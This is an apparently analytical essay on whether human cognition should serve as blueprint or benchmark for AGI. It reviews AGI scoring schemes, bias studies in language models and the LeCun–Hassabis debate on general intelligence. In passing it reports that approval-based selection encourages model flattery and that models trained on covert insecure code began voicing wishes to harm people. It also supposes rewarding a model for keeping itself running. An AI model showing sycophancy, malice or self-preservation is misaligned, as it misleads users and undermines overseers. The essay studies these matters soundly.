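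Every copy then benefits from data that only one of them processed. In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton estimates that copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits. A person would need more than 600 years to take in that much at 50 bits a second, the top of the range Korteling and colleagues give for conscious processing. The comparison is rough, since many of those bits may carry little useful knowledge.

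The advantage is real but limited. Averaging works for copies that start from the same weights, but not normally for networks trained separately. Most of the sharing also happens during training. Because a chatbot's weights stay fixed during conversations, what it learns in one does not usually reach the copies serving other people.

Sharing also lets a system learn more in total, but not more from each example. The Yale Review quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". If he is right, developers may still be able to learn from the brain how to make learning more efficient, even though it is a poor guide to storing and sharing knowledge. Hinton calls machines alien beings in the announcement of his *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* at the University of Bristol, but adds that they understand language in much the same way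 as we do.

### Survival, imitation and approval

Different training can produce different minds even on similar hardware. In *The space of minds* (November 2025), Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, compares what shaped animals with what shapes language models. He describes animal intelligence as a single point, or a small cloud, in a large space of possible intelligences.

Natural selection favoured animals that kept themselves alive in a dangerous physical world. It gave them fear, anger, disgust, and drives for status and reproduction. Social animals devote much of their brainpower to working out what others are thinking and who is an ally. Curiosity and play help them explore.

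Language models go through three other kinds of selection. Training on text makes them imitate human writing. Rewards for completing tasks then favour models that can guess what a task requires. Finally, companies compare versions of a product by how many people keep using it, which favours answers that users like and so encourages flattery. Karpathy describes this as commercial rather than biological evolution.

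He uses the same contrast to explain why models' abilities are uneven. An animal that fails at one essential task may die, so natural selection favours competence at all of them. A model that miscounts the letters in "strawberry" faces no such penalty, and developers may not train it on that task.

Karpathy's contrast supports the forecast more than the advice. In an interview the month before, he compared language models to ghosts or spirits because they imitate people and did not evolve, but he added that developers could and should make them more like animals over time (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*). The pressures can also change, since a company could reward a model for keeping itself running, or stop selecting for users' approval, without changing its hardware.

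### Replacing AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence

If human intelligence is suited to particular circumstances, the human level is an odd target for machines that face different ones. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) want the field to drop AGI as its goal. One of them is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks. They hold that humans specialize in what their ancestors needed to survive, so it makes no sense to treat humans as the model of generality.

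They propose superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI) instead. An SAI could learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and could learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills.

Goldfeder and colleagues sort existing definitions along two axes. The first is whether a system can already do tasks or can learn to do them. The second is scope, which may be anything at all, anything important, anything people can do, or anything important that people can do. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This definition requires systems that can already do tasks, and its scope is important work that people can do. SAI requires the ability to learn tasks, and its scope includes important tasks beyond human ability.

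They then apply three tests, and find a definition that fails each one:

- **Feasible.** It must be possible in theory to reach the goal. Legg and Hutter's measure fails, in their view, because it covers every environment that a computer could simulate, and no system with finite resources could do well in all of them.
- **Consistent.** A definition that claims generality must really be general. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI by the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. This fails because human abilities, on this view, are not general.
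- **Assessable.** There must be a clear way to measure progress. OpenAI's definition fails because testers would need an ever-growing list of tasks.

The feasibility objection relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no learning algorithm does better than any other on average across all possible problems. Goldfeder and colleagues add that a system with a fixed amount of energy has less for each task as the number of tasks grows, with the amount per task approaching zero. But tasks in the real world overlap. A system that has learned arithmetic can use it in both physics and accounting without relearning it. Legg and Hutter's measure also gives more weight to simpler environments, so a high score does not require equal success in all of them.

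Goldfeder and colleagues recommend specialised systems for similar reasons. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, succeeded because its developers designed it for that one problem, and Goldfeder's group doubts that a machine that also had to fold laundry would do as well. The group allows one exception, a general system that contains specialised parts and sends each task to the right one. Some language models already work roughly this way. The exception greatly narrows the disagreement, because a company could then sell one system that handles both jobs.

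SAI does not clearly pass the three tests either. Goldfeder and colleagues admit that they have not defined "utility", so nobody can yet say which tasks beyond human ability count. Learning speed is hard to compare, because a system that already knows a related skill will learn the new one faster. SAI also keeps humans as the baseline, since it requires exceeding people at any human task. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the related objection that LeCun denies there is any such thing as AGI, yet expects machines to surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent, which most people would call AGI.

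The human mind is still a source of ideas for SAI. Goldfeder and colleagues favour world models, internal models that let a system predict the results of its actions, and note that people and animals probably use them. They also point out that the brain is a system of systems, and infer that no single system will adapt as people do. An engineer can borrow a mechanism from the brain without using human performance as the target.

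They are less convincing when they argue that errors in today's language models compound from token to token, much as borderline carries do in long sums. If each token had a 0.1% chance of error, a 1,000-token answer would be error-free only 37% of the time. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one. But models now check and revise their own work, and they complete proofs and programs far longer than 1,000 tokens.

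### When a bias is a good shortcut

The long list of human biases is weaker evidence against using the human mind as a model for AI than it seems. Korteling and colleagues grant that biased reasoning often gives acceptable results in everyday life, especially when thinking takes time. Griffiths goes further and attributes both human error and human efficiency to limited computing power. It forces people to use shortcuts, which sometimes fail, but people have become very good at choosing them.

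*LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* (Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi, 2026) questions whether developers should remove cognitive biases from AI. Its main example is framing. Most people prefer a treatment described as having a 90% survival rate to one described as having a 10% mortality rate, although the two figures mean the same thing. But a doctor may choose the more hopeful wording because the treatment is good compared with the alternatives, so a patient who responds to the wording may be picking up real information about the doctor's opinion.

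Dentella and colleagues add that correcting a bias involves a choice about values. Suppose a self-driving car will hit three pedestrians unless it turns and hits one. A bias towards inaction would keep it on course, but removing that bias would not make the car neutral, since someone would still have to decide what it should do. Their article is a commentary and does not compare the decisions of more and less biased models.

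A shortcut that is good for people may be bad to build into a machine. In the example of the guess and the calculation, the guess was better only while computing power was scarce. A machine should take account of wording when it carries information, but a machine with computing power to spare has less reason to copy shortcuts that people use only to save effort.

### Human habits in machines

Language models learn from text that people wrote and pick up some human habits from it, which is another difficulty for the forecast that AI will differ from us.

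Researchers test for this with pairs of questions. In an example from Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, a neutral version asks how much to allocate to some purpose, and a second version first asks whether the model intends to allocate more than 74%. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, scores the difference as

s = k(μ_T − μ_C)/(n − 1),

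where μ_T and μ_C are the average answers with and without the added feature and n is the number of options. The factor k is 1 or −1, and makes the score positive when the answers shift as people's would. If the average on an 11-point scale rises from 5 to 7 and k is 1, the score is 2/10, or 0.2.

Kraishan gave seven models 30 management decisions, five for each of six biases. Strong anchoring was the only bias that appeared in the same direction as in humans. For framing, loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment (the tendency to keep investing in a failing project), all seven models leaned the opposite way, but with so few decisions per bias, only the framing reversal was statistically reliable. The models showed no availability bias, the tendency to judge events as more likely when examples come easily to mind.

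Psychologists often attribute human biases to fast intuition, which slower deliberation can correct. If the models worked the same way, longer reasoning should have reduced their biases, but Kraishan found no reliable reduction. But the test covered only a modest range of reasoning lengths. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens of reasoning whatever limit Kraishan requested, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged at most 620. An instruction to restate the numbers in the question lowered anchoring in all five decisions, although this could be chance.

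Anchoring also occurs in bargaining. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) repeated an earlier experiment with newer models and found that the effect was still strong. Each model played both buyer and seller against itself in 100 simulated games.

Itzhak and colleagues looked for the source of such biases. They further trained two small language models, each on the other's collection of instructions and answers as well as its own. Across 32 biases, models with the same initial training resembled each other more than models with the same later training did. So the biases come mainly from the first stage, when a model learns to predict text. The two models also had different architectures, so the text may not be the only cause.

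A bias that a model learns from text can look human without working as it does in people. *CogBias* (2026) attributes models' biases to statistical patterns in their training data, and human biases to evolution and limited resources. In *Shared Minds*, Tremblay (2026) reviews 363 articles and sees a smaller difference, arguing that human and artificial cognition both rely on statistics, association and approximation. That description fits many learning systems, so it does not establish that a person and a model arrive at a particular error in the same way. Models can also exaggerate a human bias. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* reports that models judge people's character from their faces, and that GPT-4o's bias when judging competence appeared larger than that of human participants.

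In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic make the strongest case for using people as a guide to how AI behaves. They propose that a model learns to simulate many characters while predicting text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. They recommend asking what kind of person would give the answers a developer rewards.

This helps to explain why models trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests also began to produce statements about wanting to harm people. The models did not change so broadly when the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code. We could not predict this difference from the code alone, but we could predict it by thinking about people, because someone who secretly sabotages a program is probably malicious, whereas someone who writes faulty code on request is only following instructions.

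The same approach is less useful for predicting mistakes. Models have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 despite being good at advanced mathematics. Marks and colleagues suggest that the underlying network is simulating a competent assistant but lacks the ability to do it properly. They are unsure how much of a model's behaviour their theory explains. Karpathy warns against thinking of language models as animals, but he agrees that they start by imitating human text and that everything else builds on this. The two accounts are compatible because a model can resemble a human character without having the drives that evolution gave humans.

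### Narrow systems and general models

Korteling and colleagues also expected narrow AI systems to have more influence than any AGI in the short and medium term. They predicted that there would be many of these systems, each good at a specific task and increasingly connected to the others. They thought human-like AI would be very difficult to build and would add relatively little.

By 2026, general models have taken over much of the work that Korteling and colleagues expected narrow models to do. The same language model can translate a letter, write a program and prove a theorem. They had noticed an early sign of this in GPT-3, which could learn a new language task from a few examples. They saw no reason why the method should not extend to images and sound, but they did not expect it to replace so many separate systems so soon.

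Korteling and colleagues also got the details of AI's ability profile wrong. They expected machines to excel at arithmetic, logic and memory, and to have difficulty interpreting human language for some time. Language models instead write fluently but make mistakes in long sums unless they can run a program. This profile is unlike ours, as Korteling and colleagues predicted, but it also differs from that of the calculators and databases they had in mind.

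Korteling and colleagues' emphasis on connected systems has held up better. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bownds, 2026) reproduces an essay in which Benjamin Bratton, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and James Manyika observe that the best AI agents for many purposes are now frameworks that divide up the work, not single models. A simple example is a language model that uses a calculator for a long sum. In such systems, though, a general model usually assigns the tasks, a role that Korteling and colleagues had given to people.

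## The view that the human mind is the right standard for AGI

A person can think the human mind is a poor model for building AI and still use it to judge when AI has become general. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. In an interview with Harry Stebbings, transcribed by Versolexis, he said that the brain is the only proof we have that general intelligence is possible, so it is "the bar for what AGI should be".

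There is good reason to use the human brain as a test for AGI, since a machine that could do everything the brain does would be at least as general as anything we know of. But we cannot tell from a single example which of its features general intelligence requires, and Hassabis and LeCun disagree about whether human intelligence is general.

### Reasons for comparing AI with people

People now do most of the work that society needs done, so a machine would have to match human abilities to do it. Burnell and colleagues expect that a system with a serious weakness in any of their ten faculties would fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. For example, an assistant that forgets every meeting is of limited use in an office, however well it writes.

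Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, also compare AI with people, but they distinguish ability from economic value. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly treated AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. They concede that their measure does not directly predict which jobs AI will automate.

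The comparison also makes progress measurable, because psychologists have spent more than a century developing tests of human abilities, which AI researchers can adapt.

A "human-level" standard must specify which humans to compare AI with. Hendrycks and colleagues choose a well-educated adult, and Burnell and colleagues a representative sample of adults. Hassabis sets a much higher standard. In January 2026 he told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, that an AGI should be able to produce a theory like general relativity, invent a genre of art as Picasso did, and control a body as well as an elite athlete. Solving open mathematical problems would not be enough, because the best mathematicians also come up with important conjectures.

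Kantrowitz suggested that many people would call such a machine superintelligent. Hassabis disagreed, since individual humans have done each of these things. But no individual has done all of them, so a machine that met his standard would have a wider range of abilities than any person who ever lived. For this reason, Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly avoid combining the skills of many people into one "superhuman aggregate".

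### Yardstick or blueprint

A machine can be measured against people without being built like a person. Like Burnell and colleagues, Hassabis mostly leaves open how AGI should work. He expects large models like today's to be a key component, but he borrows ideas from the brain where they seem useful. For example, he suggests that models should store only the important things, as the brain does.

Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman went further in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017). They wanted developers to give machines some of the ingredients of human learning, including an intuitive grasp of physics and of other minds, models of what causes what, and the ability to build new ideas from familiar parts.

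"Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" uses the example of the video game Frostbite, in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. A neural network called DQN scored less than a tenth as much as a human player, even though it had about 38 days' worth of play and the human had about two hours. Improved versions came close to the human score, but only with far more practice than a person needs. Comparing only final scores would miss this difference in learning efficiency.

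The example shows that people learned the game faster, but not that a machine needs the human ingredients to learn as fast. Language models have since learned a good deal of everyday physics and psychology from text, without developers building in either. They used far more data than a person gets, so the claim that people learn more efficiently holds up better than the recommendation to build in the human ingredients.

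Memory is a harder case for anyone who wants to measure only results. Suppose a user tells a chatbot an address on Monday, and the chatbot recalls it on Friday because the week's conversation still fits in its context window, the text it can process at once. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", in which a strong working memory makes up for the lack of long-term storage. Part of their objection is about results, since the method takes a lot of computation and fails on work that lasts weeks, which a longer test would reveal. But they also describe a possible solution in which the model keeps adjusting some of its weights as it gains experience, which is closer to how a brain learns.

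### How the AGI score works

Hendrycks and colleagues take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human intelligence. Psychologists arrived at it through factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory has three levels, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory in the middle, and narrow ones such as induction at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests now follow it.

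The score covers ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points, and leaves out physical skills. Each ability has several parts with their own tasks, and some parts have fixed thresholds. For example, a model earns both points for science if it gets the top mark in at least two of physics, chemistry and biology in the American Advanced Placement exams, which students take at the end of secondary school. For other parts, anyone can try the tasks on a model and judge the answers.

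| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a paragraph | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Work out how many pens someone has | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities with limited flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put four nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
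| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses of a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy a passage in 60 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5's reasoning score of 7, for example, is the sum of 2 out of 2 for deduction, 2 out of 4 for induction, 2 out of 2 for working out what other people know, 1 out of 1 for planning, and 0 out of 1 for adaptation, which means inferring an unstated rule from being told only "right" or "wrong". Adding its scores for all ten abilities gives 9 + 10 + 10 + 7 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 4 + 6 + 3 = 57.

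A model only has to pass the tests chosen for an ability to get full marks, so GPT-5 gets both points for arithmetic despite its mistakes in long sums. A score of 100% is also demanding for people. Hendrycks and colleagues say it represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, not someone who merely has a degree. They don't report what a typical graduate would score, so GPT-5's 57% does not mean it has 57% of a graduate's ability.

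In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The table therefore shows the gaps as of 2025, and later models may have closed some of them.

### What the gaps suggest building next

A list of missing abilities can also serve as a research plan. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (October 2025), Adam Khoja, who had helped devise the score, and Laura Hiscott estimated how hard it would be to gain each of the points GPT-5 had lost. They expected ordinary engineering to fix most of the problems with vision, hearing, speed and invented facts.

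Khoja and Hiscott relied mainly on how fast scores were rising. On part of a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in 2025, against a human average of 88.9%. Progress was much weaker on a test of judging whether the events in a video are physically possible, where the best models did only slightly better than chance. Khoja and Hiscott still expected ordinary engineering to improve these results, but gave little evidence beyond the general progress of the field.

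Of the gaps, they thought only long-term memory storage needed a breakthrough, one comparable in size to the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Hassabis also gives continual learning high priority. He told Kantrowitz that he considers learning synonymous with intelligence, and that a method that changes the model itself as it gains experience "has not been cracked yet". DeepMind's earlier game-playing systems could build on what they already knew, but games are far simpler than the real world.

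Hassabis also wants better world models, so that AI can plan over years. A person may spend four years on a degree to get a better job in ten, which requires some idea of how one step leads to the next. Hassabis sees video generators as a step toward such models, since a model that produces realistic scenes of moving liquids and objects has presumably learned something about how they behave. The physically impossible videos are a stricter test, because a clip can look convincing and still break the laws of physics.

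We can't tell from a list of gaps how long they will take to close. Bouchard (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, points out that researchers have worked on most of these problems for decades, and proposes forecasting each one separately. Hassabis has nevertheless become more optimistic. *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (24matins, 2026) reports that by October 2026 he expected AGI within two to three years, with several technical limits still to overcome.

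### DeepMind's cognitive profiles

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues criticised earlier measures for covering too little of human cognition and for lacking solid comparisons with people. They list ten faculties, eight of them basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions (which include planning, resisting impulses and switching between tasks). The remaining two, problem solving and social cognition, each combine several of the others.

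The list differs from the AGI score in ways that matter for a model whose abilities are uneven. Hendrycks and colleagues give mathematics a tenth of the total, but Burnell and colleagues treat it as one kind of knowledge and problem solving. They list learning, attention and social cognition separately, and include the control of a body or robot. They leave speed out of the ten because it depends partly on hardware, but recommend measuring it alongside them.

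Testing has three stages:

1. Testers give the system a range of tasks for each faculty. They keep the tasks private so that the system cannot have seen the answers in training, and an independent group checks the tasks and the results.
2. A large sample of adults does the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools. The sample should represent the population, except that everyone in it has completed at least upper secondary school.
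3. For each faculty, testers calculate the percentage of people that the system outperforms. If it does better than 620 people out of 1,000 at reasoning, it is at the 62nd percentile for reasoning.

The result is a profile of ten percentiles. A system below the human median on even one faculty will probably struggle with some real-world tasks, while one above the median on all ten should do well at many such tasks. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, though Burnell and colleagues would want further checks before drawing conclusions from that result.

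Half of people are above the median on any one faculty, but well below half are above it on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, the share would be (1/2)¹⁰, or one person in 1,024. The true share is larger because people who are strong in one faculty tend to be strong in others. A machine could therefore fail this test while being more capable overall than most of the people in the sample.

Burnell and colleagues illustrate their method with three invented systems and give no scores for real models. They launched a public contest, with $200,000 in prizes, to create tests for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, because good ones did not yet exist. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, zxsimon describes the thinking behind a winning test of executive functions. The human baselines may be harder to obtain than the tests,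 since a large, representative group of people must attempt each new task.

### How an average can hide a missing ability

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% on their scale with no long-term memory storage, which would in effect give it amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to fix the total itself. An ordinary average lets strengths make up for weaknesses, and other kinds of average do so less. Fourati uses a family of averages,

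M_p = [(s₁^p + … + s_n^p)/n]^(1/p),

where s₁ to s_n are the scores and a lower p penalises imbalance more. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which for two scores is the square root of their product. When p is −1, it is the harmonic mean. Two scores of 90 and 10 have an ordinary average of 50, a geometric mean of 30 and a harmonic mean of 18.

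Fourati took an early set of GPT-5's scores, which had an ordinary average of 58%, and calculated a geometric mean of 16% and a harmonic mean of about 0%. Averaging over all values of p from −1 to 1 gave 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

These lower figures are less reliable than they look, because they depend partly on an arbitrary choice. The geometric mean of any list that contains a 0 is 0, so Fourati replaced GPT-5's 0 for memory storage with one millionth. One thousandth would have been just as reasonable, and it would have raised the geometric mean from 16% to about 31%. The 24% also depends partly on this choice. Fourati notes that the 24% is close to GPT-5's results of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar visual patterns, but there is no particular reason to expect percentages on two different scales to match.

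Small changes in the weakest ability also have very large effects on the geometric mean. If GPT-5 had scored 30% for memory storage, the ordinary average would have risen by only three points, to 61%, but the geometric mean would have jumped to about 55%. How much the weakest ability should count depends on the work. A model without long-term memory may translate a letter perfectly well but be useless for managing a project over six months. No single formula can reflect both cases, but a profile avoids this problem by reporting each ability separately.

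### Whether machines have the same factors as people

CHC theory describes how abilities vary among people. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a general factor, g, to explain this pattern. In a typical set of tests, one common factor accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores. Psychologists still disagree about whether g is a real capacity in the brain or only a convenient summary of the correlations among test scores.

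Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for a similar factor in AI by treating models as the test-takers. The data covered 39 models from 2019 to 2025 and 14 benchmarks, but many scores were missing. Among the 19 models with results on all five main benchmarks, one factor explained 90% of the variation, far more than a single factor explains among people. Some of this reflects progress over time, because newer models are better at almost everything. After Krakauer removed that trend, the figure was 77%.

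The factor also seemed to weaken. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models appeared. Krakauer concludes that AI is becoming more specialised and is not heading towards general intelligence in Spearman's sense. But the last period contains only four models, too few to establish a change. By then, models also scored close to 100% on several benchmarks, and the small differences that remain are a poor guide to how abilities relate.

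Even a real decline would not show that individual models were becoming less general, because a general factor describes differences within a group. If a company built a thousand identical machines, each able to do everything a person can, their scores would not differ, so there would be no general factor to find. Yet every machine would meet Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI. Their score gives ten abilities equal weight, so it doesn't rely on g.

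The ten categories are more open to question. When Krakauer removed the general factor, competition mathematics grouped with advanced science questions, and school arithmetic problems grouped with writing code. Hendrycks and colleagues put both kinds of mathematics under one ability. The remaining correlations between benchmarks were mostly negative, with an average of −0.24. Removing a general factor to which five benchmarks contribute almost equally forces an average of about −0.25, so the negative correlations are not evidence of the hidden specialisation that Krakauer infers from them. The only evidence of specialisation is the grouping, which comes from just 19 models.

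Burnell and colleagues accept that some parts of human cognition may not matter for machines, and that machines will have abilities outside the list. These differences do little harm if the aim is to check whether a machine can do what people do, but they matter more when testers generalise from a few tasks. A psychologist can use a short memory test to predict how a person will do on other memory tests, because people's scores on such tests are correlated. Until researchers have shown that AI systems' scores are correlated in the same way, they need to test these systems on many more tasks within each ability.

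### What a human test measures in a model

A top mark in a physics exam usually means a student understood the course and can apply it to new questions, but a model might get the same mark because its training data included very similar questions. Krakauer cites Ilić and Gignac's study of 591 language models, in which one factor explained about 66% of the variation in results. They preferred to call this factor achievement rather than intelligence, because it mostly reflected acquired knowledge and they found little evidence of the ability to reason about new problems.

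Private questions deal with part of this problem. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend rewording questions, since a model that has only memorised an answer may fail when the wording changes. They define their score by tasks instead of fixed sets of questions, so testers can keep switching to new questions. However, this means two testers may give the same model different scores.

A model can also fail a test for a reason that would not apply to a person. Raven's Progressive Matrices, a common intelligence test, asks people to complete a pattern of shapes. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models scored below most people when they were shown the images. When the models were given a written description of the same puzzles, they scored 15 to 40 points higher, above most people. Their difficulty was largely in seeing the puzzles rather than reasoning about them. Similarly, models did much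 worse when a visual puzzle was enlarged without changing its logic, a change a person would hardly notice.

Tools also complicate testing. If a model looks up a historical date online, the test measures how well it searches rather than what it remembers. Burnell and colleagues still want to test the whole system with its built-in tools, because that is what people will use, and they would give the human participants the same tools. The software around a model can also greatly affect its score. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, OpenAI's Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar games, when it ran with the organisers' software, and 99.9% when it ran with OpenAI's own, which improved its memory.

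Psychologists trust intelligence tests partly because the results predict how people do at school and at work. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have yet to establish similar links for AI. They expect a model that plans badly to struggle with long projects, but nobody has shown how well a model's planning percentile predicts its success on such projects. Until someone does, Burnell and colleagues want developers to also test each system on the work it will do.

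## Is human intelligence general?

Hassabis and LeCun argued publicly in December 2025 about whether people have general intelligence. LeCun had said on a podcast that there was "no such thing as general intelligence". He thinks human intelligence is highly specialised and feels general only because people cannot see their own blind spots. Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports.

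Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that any finite system has to specialise somewhat in the kind of data it learns from, but he counts a system as general if its design would let it learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He had in mind the Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program. He wrote that brains and today's large AI models are approximate Turing machines.

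LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary. He granted that a trained person with unlimited pens and paper could carry out any computation. For most problems, though, that person would be extremely inefficient, and LeCun thinks a mind should be judged by how well it works with limited time and memory.

### Counting the possible tasks

LeCun supported his answer with a counting argument, which he had also used years earlier in an interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Yann LeCun*. He treats a visual task as a function that takes a pattern of on/off signals and returns yes or no, for example to indicate whether the pattern contains a face. There are 2ⁿ possible patterns of n signals, and a function returns yes or no for each one, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible functions. A memory of B bits has only 2^B possible states, so it can represent at most 2^B of those functions.

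With 10 signals there are 1,024 patterns and 2^1024 functions, or about 1.8 × 10^308. A memory of 100 bits can represent at most 2^100 of these functions (about 1.3 × 10^30), which is about one in every 10^278.

LeCun concluded that people are "ridiculously specialized" after estimating what share of the possible functions of visual input the brain can represent. About one million nerve fibres leave each eye. If each fibre is either on or off, there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible functions from these signals to a single on-or-off output, and the exponent alone has 301,030 digits. He assumed the brain has 10^14 synapses with 32 bits each, or 3.2 × 10^15 bits in all. It can therefore represent at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) functions, a vanishingly small share of the total.

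The arithmetic is correct, but it applies to every finite system. A memory of 3.2 × 10^15 bits can hold any yes/no function of up to 51 signals, fewer than the 64 pixels in an 8-by-8 black-and-white picture. With a million times as much memory, the limit would be only 71. By this standard any AI is ridiculously specialised too, including the superhuman adaptable intelligence that Goldfeder, LeCun and their colleagues want to build instead of AGI.

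Most of these functions are also not tasks that anyone could want done. They have no pattern, so describing one means listing its answer for every input, and with a million signals the list would be too long for anyone to write. LeCun compared them to heat in the interview. Physicists describe a gas with a few numbers, such as temperature and pressure, and ignore the exact position and motion of each molecule. He suggested that those motions might contain strong structure that people cannot perceive. That is possible, but we cannot find out by counting functions.

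### What the No Free Lunch theorem rules out

Both sides also refer to the No Free Lunch theorem, which Goldfeder and colleagues use to argue that no system can be good at everything. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) prove a simple version by counting.

Suppose an unknown function turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into another number in that range. A learner sees that it turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11, and has to guess what it does to 0. Most people would guess 0, because the function seems to leave numbers unchanged. But another function fits the same three observations:

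f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11),

where we keep only the remainder after dividing by 19. It turns 0 into 9. In fact 19^16 functions fit, since each of the other 16 inputs could have any of 19 answers. Exactly 19^15 of them give any particular answer for 0. If all the functions are equally likely, every guess has a 1 in 19 chance of being right, and the three observations do not help.

A learner that does better than chance must therefore have an inductive bias towards some functions. The first bias cannot come from experience with earlier problems. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model of evolution, in which each creature computes one function and dies if it gives the wrong output for the day's input. If every function is equally common at the start, the creatures that survive the first three days do no better than chance on the fourth. They suggest that real evolution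 started with a bias, because molecules form simple computing machines more readily than complicated ones.

So people must be specialised in the sense that they learn some functions more easily than others. But the theorem does not rule out a general learner in our world, because it gives equal weight to every function, including all the patternless ones. The AI researcher François Chollet, quoted in *Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020), points out that the tasks that matter in our universe are not spread evenly across all functions.

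Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, is a mathematical example of a very broad learner. It combines the predictions of all possible programs, halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Its loss is measured in bits, and giving a probability of one half to what actually happens adds one bit. If another method can be written as a 100-bit program, its total loss can be at most 100 bits lower than that of Solomonoff induction, however long the data continue. So a single learner that favours short programs can predict nearly as well as any computable method in the long run.

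No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, and a program's length depends on the programming language. Ebtekar and colleagues see preliminary evidence that leading AI systems roughly approximate Solomonoff induction. In one of the studies they cite, researchers trained a neural network to approximate it using only data from randomly generated programs. This gives some support to Hassabis's view of AI models, but it is not evidence about brains.

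### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

The term "universal intelligence", which Hassabis contrasted with general intelligence, comes from Legg and Hutter. They start from an informal definition, that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they turn it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all μ in E.

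- π is the agent, which can be anything that chooses actions, including a person at a keyboard.
- μ is an environment, such as a game, which responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to get in that environment.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
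- Υ(π), the sum, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 13 bits has an eighth of that. Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by saying that the measure should reward agents that apply Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits.

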